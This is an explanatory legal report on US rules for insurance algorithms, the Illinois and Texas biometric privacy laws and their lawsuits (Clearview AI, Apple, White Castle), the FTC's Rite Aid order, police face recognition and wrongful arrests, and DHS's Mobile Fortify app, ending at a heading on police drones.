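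Because states regulate insurance, the rules differ across the country. California, Hawaii and Massachusetts don't let car insurers use credit scores to set premiums, but most states do. A driver with poor credit and a clean record can therefore pay much less in one of those three states than in a neighboring one. Regulators can compare the results of different rules, but many drivers have no protection from a practice that other states consider unfair.

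Strict state rules can also backfire. California long required home insurers to base the wildfire part of their rates on past losses instead of computer models of future fires. Insurers complained that this kept premiums too low for the risk, and several large ones stopped or limited sales of new policies, though construction costs and the price of reinsurance also contributed. California began to allow the models at the end of 2024, on the condition that insurers sell more policies in fire-prone areas.

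States have reduced some of the variation in their rules themselves. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. Within two years about half the states had issued it in some form. Its governance standards are much like Colorado's, but it doesn't require a particular test for racial bias. Insurers get similar paperwork in many states, and a state can still write a stricter rule.

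McCarran-Ferguson also protects these rules from a federal AI law that doesn't mention insurance. If Congress passed a general ban on state regulation of algorithms, Colorado could argue that its insurance regulation survived because the new statute did not specifically relate to insurance. Colorado could not make that argument for its separate, general statute on AI decisions.

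## Face recognition by companies: the Illinois biometric law, Clearview AI and Rite Aid

Congress has never passed a statute on how companies may use face recognition. Illinois passed one in 2008. It lets people sue a company that scans their faces or fingerprints without written consent, and Facebook, Google, TikTok and Snap have paid a combined total of almost $900 million to settle such suits. Texas has a similar statute that only its attorney general can enforce. The FTC has relied on its general power over unfair practices in face recognition cases.

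### How software recognises a face

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers, called a template or faceprint, and then compares lists. Apple's Photos app does this to group pictures of the same person. *Apple loses bid to end Illinois suit over faceprints in iPhone Photos* (Rijo, 2026) describes the steps, based on a judge's account of the app. A neural network, a program that learns from examples, draws a box around each face in a picture. The app then crops the picture to the box and produces a faceprint of 128 numbers.

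Developers train such software on many photographs of known people until two pictures of the same person produce similar lists of numbers. If each list had only three numbers, two photographs of Ana might give (0.2, 0.9, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.8, 0.4), and a photograph of Ben (0.9, 0.1, 0.5). The program measures the distance between two lists as if they were points in space. Ana's lists are 0.14 apart, while Ben's list is 1.07 from Ana's first. If the company treats anything closer than 0.6 as a match, the program matches Ana's two photographs and rejects Ben's. A higher cutoff would find more true matches but also more false ones.

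Illinois legislators worried about leaks of biometric data. The findings that open the Illinois General Assembly's *Biometric Information Privacy Act* (2008) say that people can change a stolen Social Security number but have "no recourse" once someone else has their biometrics. That is slightly too strong for templates, the lists of numbers that software computes from faces. Other companies' software usually can't use a stolen template, and the company it was stolen from can compute a new one with a different network. But the new template still describes the same face. Researchers have also rebuilt recognisable faces from templates, and a thief with the right software could use a template labelled with a person's name to identify them in later photographs.

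### What Illinois requires

The bankruptcy of Pay By Touch in late 2007 prompted the act. The company had installed finger scanners in grocery stores so that customers could pay without a card, and when it failed, they did not know whether its creditors could sell their prints. The legislature passed the act unanimously in 2008, after a campaign led by the American Civil Liberties Union of Illinois, according to the group's *Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA)*.

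The act covers fingerprints, voiceprints, scans of the retina or iris, and scans of hand or face geometry. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, and get a signed release. It must publish a retention schedule and destroy the data once they have served their purpose or within three years of the person's last dealings with the company, whichever comes first. It may not sell the data even with consent. An employer may make the release a condition of the job, so a worker may have little choice about signing.

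The act exempts government agencies, financial institutions covered by federal privacy rules, and contractors working for state or local agencies. A photograph is not a biometric identifier under the act, but federal judges have generally held that a face scan made from a photograph can be one.

Anyone "aggrieved" by a violation can sue for $1,000 if the company was negligent, or $5,000 if it acted recklessly or on purpose. People who can prove a larger loss can claim that instead. A winning plaintiff can also recover lawyers' fees, which makes it worthwhile for lawyers to take small cases.

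### From one thumbprint to $17 billion

Hardly anyone sued under the act in its first seven years. A 14-year-old boy on a school trip to a Six Flags amusement park had to scan his thumb to get a season pass. The park had not told him or his mother beforehand, and it had no public policy on how long it would keep the print, according to the Illinois State Bar Association. When his mother sued, Six Flags argued that nobody had stolen or misused the print, so the boy had lost nothing. In *Rosenbach v. Six Flags Entm't Corp* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled unanimously for his mother, holding that a violation of the boy's rights under the act was enough to sue. The court reasoned that if people had to wait until someone misused their data, the act could not prevent the harm that worried the legislature.

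Congress could not have copied this rule in full because, under the U.S. Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, people who sue in federal court must show a concrete harm even if Congress has given them a right to sue. State courts don't have to follow that limit. Federal appeals courts have treated some violations of the Illinois act as concrete harms, so many of the cases proceed in federal court. Plaintiffs who can't show a concrete harm there can still sue in an Illinois court.

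White Castle, a hamburger chain, required its staff to scan a finger to see their pay stubs and use its computers. Latrina Cothron, a manager, sued, and the company argued that she was too late because her claim dated from her first scan after the act took effect. In *Cothron v. White Castle System, Inc* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled by four votes to three that a claim arises at every scan, not only the first. The ruling saved Cothron's suit but multiplied the possible damages. Insurance Journal's *Illinois Supreme Court* (2023) reported that White Castle's liability could exceed $17 billion, with as many as 9,500 workers in the proposed class. The majority said that judges could award less than the maximum and invited the legislature to reconsider.

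The legislature did so in August 2024. Repeated scans of the same finger by the same method now count as one violation, as do repeated transfers of the scan to the same recipient. The table gives the most one worker could claim after 1,000 scans.

| | Negligent company | Reckless or intentional violation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the amendment, scans only | $1 million | $5 million |
| Before, if the company also sent every scan to a payroll firm | $2 million | $10 million |
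| After the amendment, scans only | $1,000 | $5,000 |
| After, if the company also sent every scan to a payroll firm | $2,000 | $10,000 |

White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, or roughly $1,000 per worker before lawyers' fees. The company was never likely to pay the $17 billion, but even a small chance of ruin gives an employer a strong reason to settle a weak case.

The amendment did not mention pending suits. Reginald Clay, who collected and delivered shipping containers at Union Pacific rail yards, counted about 1,500 scans of his finger and could have sought $7.5 million at $5,000 per scan, according to Duane Morris' *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. On April 1, 2026, the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that the new limit applies to pending cases. Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages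 Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026) explains that Illinois law applies changes in remedies, but not changes in duties, to old cases. The legislature had rewritten only the section on damages. The court added that plaintiffs had never been guaranteed a particular sum, since damages were always at the judge's discretion.

Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively* notes that Illinois appellate courts had not yet ruled on retroactivity and don't have to follow a federal court's reading of an Illinois statute. The firm adds that smaller damages may leave some cases below the minimum amount for federal court, which could send them to state court.

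Union Pacific has had less success with the act's exemption for government contractors. A class action against it by potentially thousands of truck drivers can proceed, according to Bilyk (2026), in *State contractor exemption doesn’t shield UP from truckers’ IL fingerprint scan suit*. Many unionised workers can't bring such suits, because the Illinois Supreme Court held in 2023 that federal labour law preempts their claims when a union contract gives the employer broad authority to run the workplace. They have to use the contract's grievance procedure instead.

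### Who holds a faceprint on a phone?

In the largest pending case, Illinois residents accuse Apple of making faceprints of people in their Photos libraries without consent. According to Young (2026), in *Apple faces $32.5bn Illinois lawsuit over iPhone face scans*, Apple could owe up to $32.5 billion, which is the $5,000 maximum multiplied by 6.5 million.

Apple admits that it didn't give Illinois users the notice or get the written consent that the act requires for biometric data. It argues that faceprints are not biometric data under the act, and that it doesn't have them because it can't read the encrypted copies it syncs through its servers. Rijo reports that Judge Nancy Rosenstengel rejected the encryption argument on September 30, 2026. She reasoned that a company controls data if it can lock, move or delete it, even if it can't read it. She removed one group of users whose claim rested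 only on cropped pictures of faces. She also declined to hold Apple liable before trial. The trial will have to settle whether the 128 numbers are a scan of "face geometry", whether they can identify anyone, and whether Apple controls the faceprints that stay on a phone.

Samsung won a similar case in the Seventh Circuit in August. The court upheld the dismissal of a suit by Samsung phone and tablet users because they hadn't plausibly alleged that the company has their data, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*. Together the two rulings give phone makers a reason to store faceprints on customers' devices rather than on their own servers. That also reduces the risk of a large leak, though neither company has asked the friends and relatives in the pictures for permission.

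### Clearview's search engine for faces

Clearview AI, a New York company, copied photographs from social media and other public websites and turned them into face templates. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back the other pictures of that person in the database, with links to the pages they came from. The Seventh Circuit pointed out in *In re Clearview AI* (2026) that those pages may reveal the person's name, friends, religion or politics. By 2025 the database held more than 60 billion images, according to the National Law Review.

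Clearview's early customers included private companies that wanted to identify people in security footage. After The New York Times exposed the business in January 2020, the ACLU sued Clearview in an Illinois court. The company argued that the First Amendment protected its analysis of publicly available photographs. The judge agreed that the amendment applied but held that Illinois had good enough reason to require consent before a company makes a faceprint, and she let the case proceed.

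In the May 2022 settlement, Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with the Illinois act. Clearview can't realistically get a signed release from every Illinois resident whose picture it has scraped, so it now sells only to government agencies and their contractors. It also agreed to let Illinois residents opt out of its search results and to deny Illinois state and local police access to the database for five years.

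People elsewhere sued too, and a federal court in Chicago combined their cases. A retired judge who mediated the talks said Clearview could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars, so the lawyers settled for a claim on the company itself. If Clearview went public or somebody bought it, the class would receive the value of a 23 percent stake, which was $51.75 million at a valuation of $225 million. A court-appointed official could instead demand 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval, if he did so by September 30, 2027.

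The lawyers divided the money according to the strength of each state's law. Each person in Illinois would get ten shares, each person in California, New York or Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one.

Two members of the nationwide class, represented by the advocacy group Public Citizen, objected that the settlement let Clearview continue its business and tied victims' payments to the company's success. They cited *Injury Equity* (Schaack, 2025), a law review comment that criticised such deals for "transforming victims into shareholders". Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025) reports that a bipartisan group of states backed the objectors and asked that people everywhere at least have the right to opt out.

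On July 13, 2026, the Seventh Circuit threw out the settlement because nobody had negotiated solely for the people who would get one share under the ten-five-one split. Every class representative who approved the split lived in one of the favoured states. All eight original representatives had refused the deal, and the lead lawyers had found four new ones. The court saw nothing inherently wrong with paying in equity, since the likely alternative was bankruptcy and perhaps no payment at all. It also accepted the lack of an injunction, because only Illinois residents had a claim under the Illinois act, the ACLU had already won an injunction, and the rest of the country was relying on a speculative theory that Clearview had unjustly enriched itself. It sent the case back to the trial court.

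A better negotiator might win the nationwide class two shares instead of one, but its members would still have no statute to rely on. The court observed that when a new state law required it, Clearview had extended its opt-out to other states or stopped doing business in them. California and Virginia residents have benefited. New York residents had not by July, although their state senate had passed a biometric bill in June.

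### Texas: one plaintiff, larger cheques

Texas also requires companies to give notice and get consent before they capture a face scan for a commercial purpose, but neither has to be in writing. Penalties run up to $25,000 per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue. The present statute took effect in 2009, but the first case came in 2022, when Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Meta over the Facebook feature that suggested names for people in photographs. In July 2024, Meta agreed to pay $1.4 billion over five years. In May 2025, Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion to settle claims over biometric data, location tracking and private browsing.

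Facebook had already paid $650 million to settle an Illinois class action over the same feature. The Texas settlement was more than twice as large but came to less per resident, roughly $45 compared with $51 in Illinois. Illinois users who filed a claim received about $400 each, while the Texas money went to the state.

A Texas attorney general is unlikely to pursue a small employer over a fingerprint clock, so the employer has little to fear from the statute and its workers have little protection. Enforcement also depends on who holds the office. Texans had much the same rights against Facebook in 2012 as in 2022, but nobody enforced them until 2022.

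Texas amended its biometric statute in 2025, partly with companies like Clearview in mind. Since January 2026, a company can't treat a photograph on the internet as proof of consent unless the person in it made it public. The amendment also exempts much AI training, as long as nobody uses the system to identify a particular person.

### Rite Aid and the problem of false matches

The Illinois and Texas laws are about permission. Neither requires the software to be accurate, and accuracy was the main problem at Rite Aid.

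Rite Aid used face recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 (Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid Settles FTC Allegations Regarding Use of Facial Recognition Technology*). Staff enrolled pictures of people they suspected of shoplifting or other trouble, and employees got an alert when a camera matched a shopper with one of these pictures. The FTC alleged that the system produced thousands of false matches (Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*). Employees followed innocent customers, searched them or accused them in front of their families. In one case, they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl. Over five days, a single picture set off more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores, too many for one person to have visited in that time.

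The FTC said Rite Aid had let staff enrol blurry images, had never regularly tested the system's accuracy after installing it, and had barely trained the employees who used it. The company also had not checked for bias, although it used the technology disproportionately in neighbourhoods where white residents were not the largest group, according to EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* (2023).

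The FTC could act without a face recognition statute because it treated Rite Aid's carelessness as an unfair practice under Section 5. It also alleged that Rite Aid had breached a 2010 data security order. Besides the five-year ban, Rite Aid had to delete the images and any algorithms it had built from them, and set up a monitoring programme before using such a system again. It paid no fine, and the customers it had wrongly accused received nothing under the order. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025, so the order now matters mainly as a warning to other retailers.

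A store with accurate face recognition software and well-trained guards could probably satisfy the FTC without asking shoppers' permission. In Illinois, the same store would also need a written release from everyone who walked in. The Illinois biometric act doesn't require the software to be accurate, so a store that collected the releases could use software as inaccurate as Rite Aid's without breaking that law.

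The FTC has also used its power to act against deceptive business practices. In January 2025 it finalised an order against IntelliVision, a software company that had advertised its face recognition as free of racial and gender bias without evidence.

### The quarrel over the Illinois act

Business groups say the act punishes paperwork mistakes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Motion of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2025), filed in Clay's case, cites more than 2,000 suits since 2017. The defendants include a nursing home, a popcorn company, a tortilla maker and a ping-pong bar. Many of the disputes are over clocks that workers touch to start a shift. The brief argues that small firms without legal departments can easily miss the rules. It calculates that a company whose 100 employees clocked in and out by fingerprint could have owed between $96 million and $480 million for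 one year under *Cothron*.

In 2022, in the first of these cases to reach a jury, the railroad BNSF lost to 45,600 truck drivers who had scanned their fingers at its gates. The drivers did not have to show that anyone had misused their fingerprints. The judge awarded them $228 million but later set the award aside because damages are discretionary, and BNSF settled for $75 million.

The objection that damages could be ruinous was sound, but the amendment has resolved most of it. By the Chamber's arithmetic, the 100-employee company now faces between $200,000 and $1 million. That is still a lot for a small firm whose workers lost nothing, but the firm could have avoided it with a one-page form, a public policy and a schedule for deleting data. The ACLU of Illinois says the act is meant to keep people in control of their own biometric data, and on that view a worker whose employer never asked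 has lost that control. Further injury would also be hard to prove, because a person whose template leaks may never find out which company lost it.

Some companies have also withheld products from Illinois residents. In 2018 Google offered an app that matched selfies with faces in famous paintings, but not to people in Illinois. Sony doesn't sell its Aibo robot dog in the state, because the dog learns to recognise its owners' faces. In December 2025 Amazon let Ring doorbells identify familiar visitors, except in Illinois, Texas and Portland, Oregon.

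Sony could presumably ask the dog's owner to sign a consent form. Consent is harder to get for a doorbell camera, because a delivery driver can't sign a release before walking up the path. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected to Amazon's feature because people who pass the camera have not agreed to a scan. The act deprives a Chicago homeowner of a useful way to know when her children get home, but it also spares her neighbours a face scan every time they pass.

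### Has Illinois made a national rule?

Illinois's biometric law has changed company behaviour across the country mainly where companies could not easily treat Illinois separately. Clearview can't tell from a scraped photograph where the person in it lives, so it had no practical way to sell private customers a database without Illinois faces. Amazon knows the address of every Ring doorbell, so it could switch off face recognition in Illinois alone.

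The Illinois act's influence on Facebook is less certain. Facebook shut down its face recognition feature worldwide in November 2021, the year a judge approved the $650 million settlement, and said it would delete more than a billion templates. It could probably have limited the change to Illinois. But the FTC and European regulators had also pressed the company over face recognition, and it did not name the Illinois act as the reason.

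Few other legislatures have copied individuals' right to sue, which gave the Illinois act its force. Washington State's 2017 biometric law and Colorado's 2024 law leave enforcement to public officials. The Illinois act protects a shopper in Ohio from a store that wants to run her face through Clearview, but the store can still build its own face database without asking her.

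## Face recognition by police and federal agents

A police officer who trusts a false match can put an innocent person in jail, a more serious harm than being followed or thrown out of a store by Rite Aid's guards. The Illinois biometric act exempts state and local agencies, and the FTC has no authority over police departments. The limits on police come from the Fourth Amendment, which governs searches and arrests nationwide, and from state statutes. Congress has passed no law on how police may use face recognition, which matters most for federal agents because states cannot regulate their use of it.

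### From a camera still to a list of names

A detective starts with a picture of an unknown suspect, called the probe, which is often a still from a security camera. The software turns the probe into a template and compares it with every template in a gallery, such as a state's mugshots or driver's licence photos. It ranks the most similar faces, and an examiner searches the list for the suspect.

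*Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) contrasts investigative searches with automatic ones. Grother works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that tests this software. An automatic system accepts a match only above a set score. An investigative search has no minimum score, so it returns candidates even when the culprit's picture isn't in the gallery.

Suppose police run 1,000 searches, the gallery contains the culprit in 600 of them, and the software ranks him first in 99 percent of those 600. The top candidate is then the culprit in 594 searches and an innocent person in the other 406. The culprit was missing from the gallery in 400 of those 406, and the software ranked someone else above him in the other six.

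NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* warns that a similarity score is not the probability of a match. The examiner still has to decide whether any candidate is the suspect, which is hard because the software picked the candidates from a gallery of perhaps millions for their resemblance to the suspect.

After face recognition software suggests a candidate, detectives often show a witness six photographs, one of the candidate and five of other people. The ACLU points out that the candidate will probably look more like the suspect than the other five do, because the software chose him for his resemblance. The witness may pick him for the same reason, in which case the witness's choice does not independently confirm the software's match.

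### What the accuracy tests measure

The best face recognition software is close to perfect on good photographs. In early 2023 an algorithm from the French company Idemia correctly matched 99.88 percent of faces in NIST's mugshot test, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it led the mugshot tests, the largest of which used a gallery of 12 million people, and that it had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry.

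For his talk in June, Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people. The portrait ranked first even when the search used a photo taken in 2021 or one in full profile. He says a search will succeed every time if the software is recent and among the best, the person is in the gallery, the gallery photo isn't too old, and the search photo is unaltered and reasonably clear.

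Security cameras often don't capture a clear image of the person being sought. Grother shows that very small images, 32 by 24 pixels in his example, can give two different people a high similarity score. A turned head also raises the rates of both false and missed matches. A search with a bad image can therefore return the wrong person with a convincing score, when it would be safer to return no match.

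NIST also measures how often the software matches someone who isn't in the gallery to someone who is. In one example, this false-positive rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for East European women. In another, it was about 19 times higher for West African women than for East European women. Part of the first gap comes from the test gallery, which held more than three times as many East Asian women as East European women, giving more chances of a false match. That can't explain the second gap, because the gallery held fewer than half as many West African women as East European women. Developers may have trained the software on too few faces from some groups, according to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*.

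Demographic gaps vary greatly between products. The top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences, as Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* reports, but a police department may be running an older one. NIST tests for these gaps by searching visa-style portraits against border photographs, and nobody has comparable figures for the blurred stills from shop ceiling cameras that detectives often have.

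### Robert Williams and the Detroit settlement

In October 2018 a thief took five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The Michigan State Police compared a dim still from the store's video with a gallery that included driver's licence photographs. Robert Williams's old licence photograph came up as the ninth most likely match. Detectives put it in a photo lineup and showed the lineup to a security contractor who had watched the video but never seen the thief in person. She picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him on his lawn in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

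The photo police ran through the software was poor, and later safeguards did not catch the error. The lineup repeated the software's choice, and a magistrate approved an arrest warrant without learning how weak the match was. Williams sued, and in June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and change its rules on face recognition.

Under an agreement that a federal court can enforce for four years, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face recognition result or on a witness's identification in a lineup held straight after the search. Before holding a lineup, they need independent and reliable evidence linking the person the search identified to the crime. The agreement also required the department to train its officers in the technology's risks and review every case since 2017 in which it had used face recognition to get an arrest warrant.

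Detroit police searches using facial recognition have fallen 91 percent since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). That suggests the restrictions have had an effect, though the figure doesn't show how many of the searches detectives gave up would have been careless and how many useful.

### Fifteen known cases, and probably more

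By June 2026, the ACLU knew of 15 people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a false face recognition match, according to its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Due to False Facial Recognition* (2026). At least one more case has come to light since, that of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who spent time in jail in Kentucky over a forged cheque. Kentucky is not among the ten states that ACLU of Florida's *Florida man sues police over wrongful arrest due to false facial recognition* listed that month.

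The true number is almost certainly higher. According to a summary in the AI Incident Database, The Washington Post found in 2024 that police had arrested hundreds of people after face recognition linked them to a crime, and that many never learned it had been used. Many of those people may have been guilty, so neither figure gives an error rate.

In most of the known cases, according to the people arrested, officers treated the match as an identification and skipped a check that would have cleared the suspect. Police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, for example, were looking for a regular customer at a restaurant, but Robert Dillon lived five hours away and told them he had never been to the city. A search of licence-plate cameras did not find his car near the restaurant. The ACLU of Florida (2026) says the police left all this out of their warrant application.

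In July 2025, US Marshals arrested a 50-year-old Tennessee grandmother named Lipps at gunpoint after a mistaken facial recognition match, while she was looking after four small children. She is suing Fargo, North Dakota, and one of its detectives for $10 million (TechSpot, *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake launches $10 million*, 2026). She spent six months in jail, and her complaint says the police had no evidence except the match (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman who spent six months*, 2026). Reno police arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's system matched him, without running the search themselves (Burt, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*, 2026).

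Most of the people wrongly arrested have been Black, though Dillon is white. Less biased software would probably reduce the disparity, but it wouldn't make officers check whether a suspect was far away when the crime happened.

### State limits on the police

By the end of 2024, about fifteen states had passed some limit on police face recognition. Maryland's 2024 law allows it only for listed crimes, including violent crimes, child abuse, human trafficking, stalking and some gun and drug offences, and for other crimes that pose a substantial and continuing threat to public safety. Ordinary theft isn't on the list, so a search like the one for the Shinola thief would be hard to justify in Maryland.

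Maryland police may use a match to help establish probable cause, the level of suspicion an arrest requires, but they also need independently obtained evidence. A judge would have to decide whether a lineup built around the match is independent enough. The Detroit settlement has an explicit rule on this, and Maryland's law would be stronger with one too. Prosecutors can't offer a match as evidence at trial, and must tell the defence that police used the software, which system and databases they searched, and which results they followed up. A defendant who learns that he was ninth on the list can use that to challenge the evidence police gathered afterwards.

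Montana's 2023 law relies mainly on a check before the search. Except in emergencies, police need a warrant to search for a suspect with face recognition, and the crime must be serious. The law also bans continuous face surveillance of public places. A judge can stop an officer from identifying people at a protest, but the warrant does little to prevent a false match because nobody knows yet whom the software will return. Maryland's corroboration rule addresses that error better.

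Remedies are the weakest part of these statutes. Maine's 2021 law excludes evidence that police obtain by breaking it and lets people sue for a court order, but doesn't provide damages. A person who wants money for a wrongful arrest usually relies on Section 1983, an 1871 federal civil rights statute that allows suits against state and local officials who violate the Constitution. It has produced modest sums, such as the $200,000 a Louisiana sheriff paid to a man who had spent nearly a week in jail.

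### What the Fourth Amendment adds

The Fourth Amendment already requires probable cause for an arrest in every state. On November 6, 2026, a federal judge in Kentucky let Osorio's suit proceed, holding that police may not arrest someone on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The judge also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. The complaint says the detective ignored the police department's policy, which treated matches only as leads. If other courts follow the ruling, officers in states with no statute will have a similar reason to find more evidence.

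The law is less settled on whether the search itself needs a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), investigators obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's phone location records from his phone company without a warrant. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that this was a search because the records gave a detailed account of his movements. In June 2026, it extended the principle in *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about a Virginia bank robbery, holding that taking even a few hours of a user's location data from a technology company is a search (UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026)). The Court left it to lower courts to decide whether the warrant police had used was valid (Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court geofence ruling expands constitutional privacy protection for electronic records* (2026)).

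The Constitution probably does not require police to get a warrant for an ordinary face recognition search. Matching one still photograph identifies a person, while the phone records in *Carpenter* showed where someone had been over four months. The Supreme Court remarked in 1973 that nobody can reasonably expect his face to be a mystery to the world, and in *Carpenter* it said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras. A network of cameras that identified everyone who passed and kept the records would look much more like the tracking in *Carpenter*.

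Lower courts may still resist that step. Law360's *7th Circ. Skeptical Of Reviving License Plate Surveillance Suit* reports that in September 2026 a Seventh Circuit panel seemed sceptical of a challenge to the Illinois State Police's licence-plate cameras, whose data the police keep for months. Until judges settle the question, a state that wants to require a warrant has to pass a law, as Montana did.

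### Leads, warrants and bans

Police departments argue that a match is a lead like any other, and that other ways of identifying suspects also fail. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to most of the American convictions that DNA evidence later overturned. In 2018 police in Maryland used the state's face recognition system to identify a man who had shot five people dead at the Capital Gazette newspaper and would not give his name. The software can also help defendants. A Florida public defender used Clearview to find a witness who had pulled his client from the passenger seat of a crashed car, and prosecutors dropped a charge of vehicular homicide.

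Few figures show how often face recognition solves crimes. New York City's police reported 2,510 possible matches from 9,850 requests in 2019, including possible matches in 68 murders, but did not say how many led to a conviction. The department said at the time that it knew of no false arrest caused by a match, but the ACLU now lists New York among the states with such arrests. The criminologist Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues found in 2024 that homicide and other serious violence fell more in cities whose police adopted the technology. In an earlier study, Johnson and other colleagues found that its use was associated with a wider gap between Black and white arrest rates. Cities choose when to adopt it, often along with other changes, so neither study proves that the software was responsible.

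The ACLU and other groups want a ban, or at least a warrant requirement. They object partly because of wrongful arrests, and partly because the technology lets police identify anyone at a demonstration or outside a clinic, a power that grows as accuracy improves. San Francisco passed the first city ban in 2019, but bans have proved hard to keep in place and to enforce. Virginia all but banned local police from using the technology in 2021 and allowed it again a year later, and San Francisco officers got around their city's ban by asking neighbouring departments to run searches.

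The known wrongful arrests most directly support a strict corroboration rule, because requiring independent evidence would have prevented most of them. The argument for requiring a warrant or banning face recognition depends more on the danger of surveillance than on past errors. A legislature could reasonably adopt both Maryland's rule and Montana's, since they address different risks. In 2022, Representative Ted Lieu first introduced a bill that would have combined the two nationally, but Congress has not passed it.

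### Mobile Fortify

Immigration agents can now use Mobile Fortify, a phone app from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), to run searches on the street. The app photographs a person's face or fingerprints and immediately searches federal databases, including border-crossing photographs, Border Patrol records and a central store of immigration histories. Congress had authorised a biometric system to track foreigners as they entered and left the country. At the border, the government had limited how long it kept the data and let citizens opt out.

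Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet* describes the allegations in Illinois and Chicago's January 2026 lawsuit against DHS. Agents had used a face recognition app more than 100,000 times since about June 2025. They could scan people without knowing whether they were citizens or having any specific reason to suspect them, and people could not refuse. DHS keeps every image for 15 years, including images of citizens. Jesus Gutierrez, a Chicago man, told agents he was a citizen but had no identification with him. They handcuffed him and scanned his face in an unmarked car before letting him go. The complaint also alleges that by February 2025 DHS had withdrawn a directive that required bias testing.

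DHS has called the app lawful and said that it uses a high matching threshold, which should produce fewer false matches than a detective's open-ended list. The scan ended Gutierrez's detention, and an accurate app could do the same for other citizens who aren't carrying papers. But NIST's findings suggest that a hurried phone picture is more likely to produce an error than a posed one, and DHS has published no error rate for street use. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said in 2025 that officials had told the committee an agent could treat a match as definitive even if a birth certificate contradicted it. If so, agents using the app have no duty to look for the independent evidence that Detroit's police now need.

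On November 30, 2026, Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago. She found that they lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim, because they wanted an order against future conduct but had sued after the Chicago operation had mostly ended (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Opinion and Order* (2026)). She did not decide whether the scans were legal. The state and city may file again by February 1, and she advised them to challenge only policies that agents are enforcing at the time of filing, according to Raw Story's *Judge turns Trump court victory on its head by exposing means to* (2026). Face scanning was one of seven policies in the complaint, so a narrower suit could focus on it if agents are still scanning people in Illinois.

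### What Illinois can and can't control

Illinois could not simply extend its biometric act to federal agents, because intergovernmental immunity protects federal operations even from sensible state rules that apply to everyone. In 1920 the Supreme Court held that Maryland couldn't punish a post office driver for delivering the mail without a state driving licence. Requiring agents to get a signed release before each scan would interfere with federal work far more than that licence rule did. States are also limited in how they can put pressure on federal suppliers. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held that California couldn't ban private immigration detention centres, because that would give the state control over how the federal government detained people.

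The state therefore had to argue from federal law. It claimed that DHS had exceeded the powers Congress gave it, violated the statute that governs agencies' decisions, and infringed the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers the Constitution doesn't give to the federal government. If Congress clearly authorised the scans, most of these claims would fail. The people scanned would also have trouble suing the agents, because Section 1983 covers state and local officials, and the Supreme Court has almost eliminated the equivalent lawsuits against federal ones.

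A state has much firmer control over its own officers and records. The Supreme Court held in 1997 that Congress can't order local police to carry out a federal programme. Illinois's TRUST Act limits how much local police can help with civil immigration enforcement, and the Trump administration sued to overturn it. A federal judge dismissed the suit in July 2025, reasoning that striking down the state's policies as discrimination or regulation would be an "end-run around the Tenth Amendment" (Bloomberg Government's *Chicago Wins Dismissal of Trump Suit Over Sanctuary City Policy* (2025)). She also rejected the argument that the policies directly regulated the federal government (Jhaveri, Price and Arun's *United States v. State of Illinois* (2025)). The Seventh Circuit heard the appeal on October 29, 2026, and had not ruled by the end of November.

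After researchers found that immigration agents had been searching Maryland's driver's licence photographs, the state passed a law in 2021 that requires a warrant for such searches in civil immigration cases. The law covers millions of residents' photographs, but not the ones used by the face recognition app Mobile Fortify. The federal government took those itself, at airports and borders, and only Congress, the courts or DHS can restrict their use.

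## Drone surveillance: federal airspace and state privacy rules

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides where and how police drones may fly, because a drone is legally an aircraft. State law and the Fourth Amendment mostly govern what officers may film, how long they may keep the footage and what they may search it for. Since 2025 the FAA has made it much easier for police to get permission to fly, but Congress has passed no general statute on what they may do with the recordings.

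### Sending a drone to a 911 call

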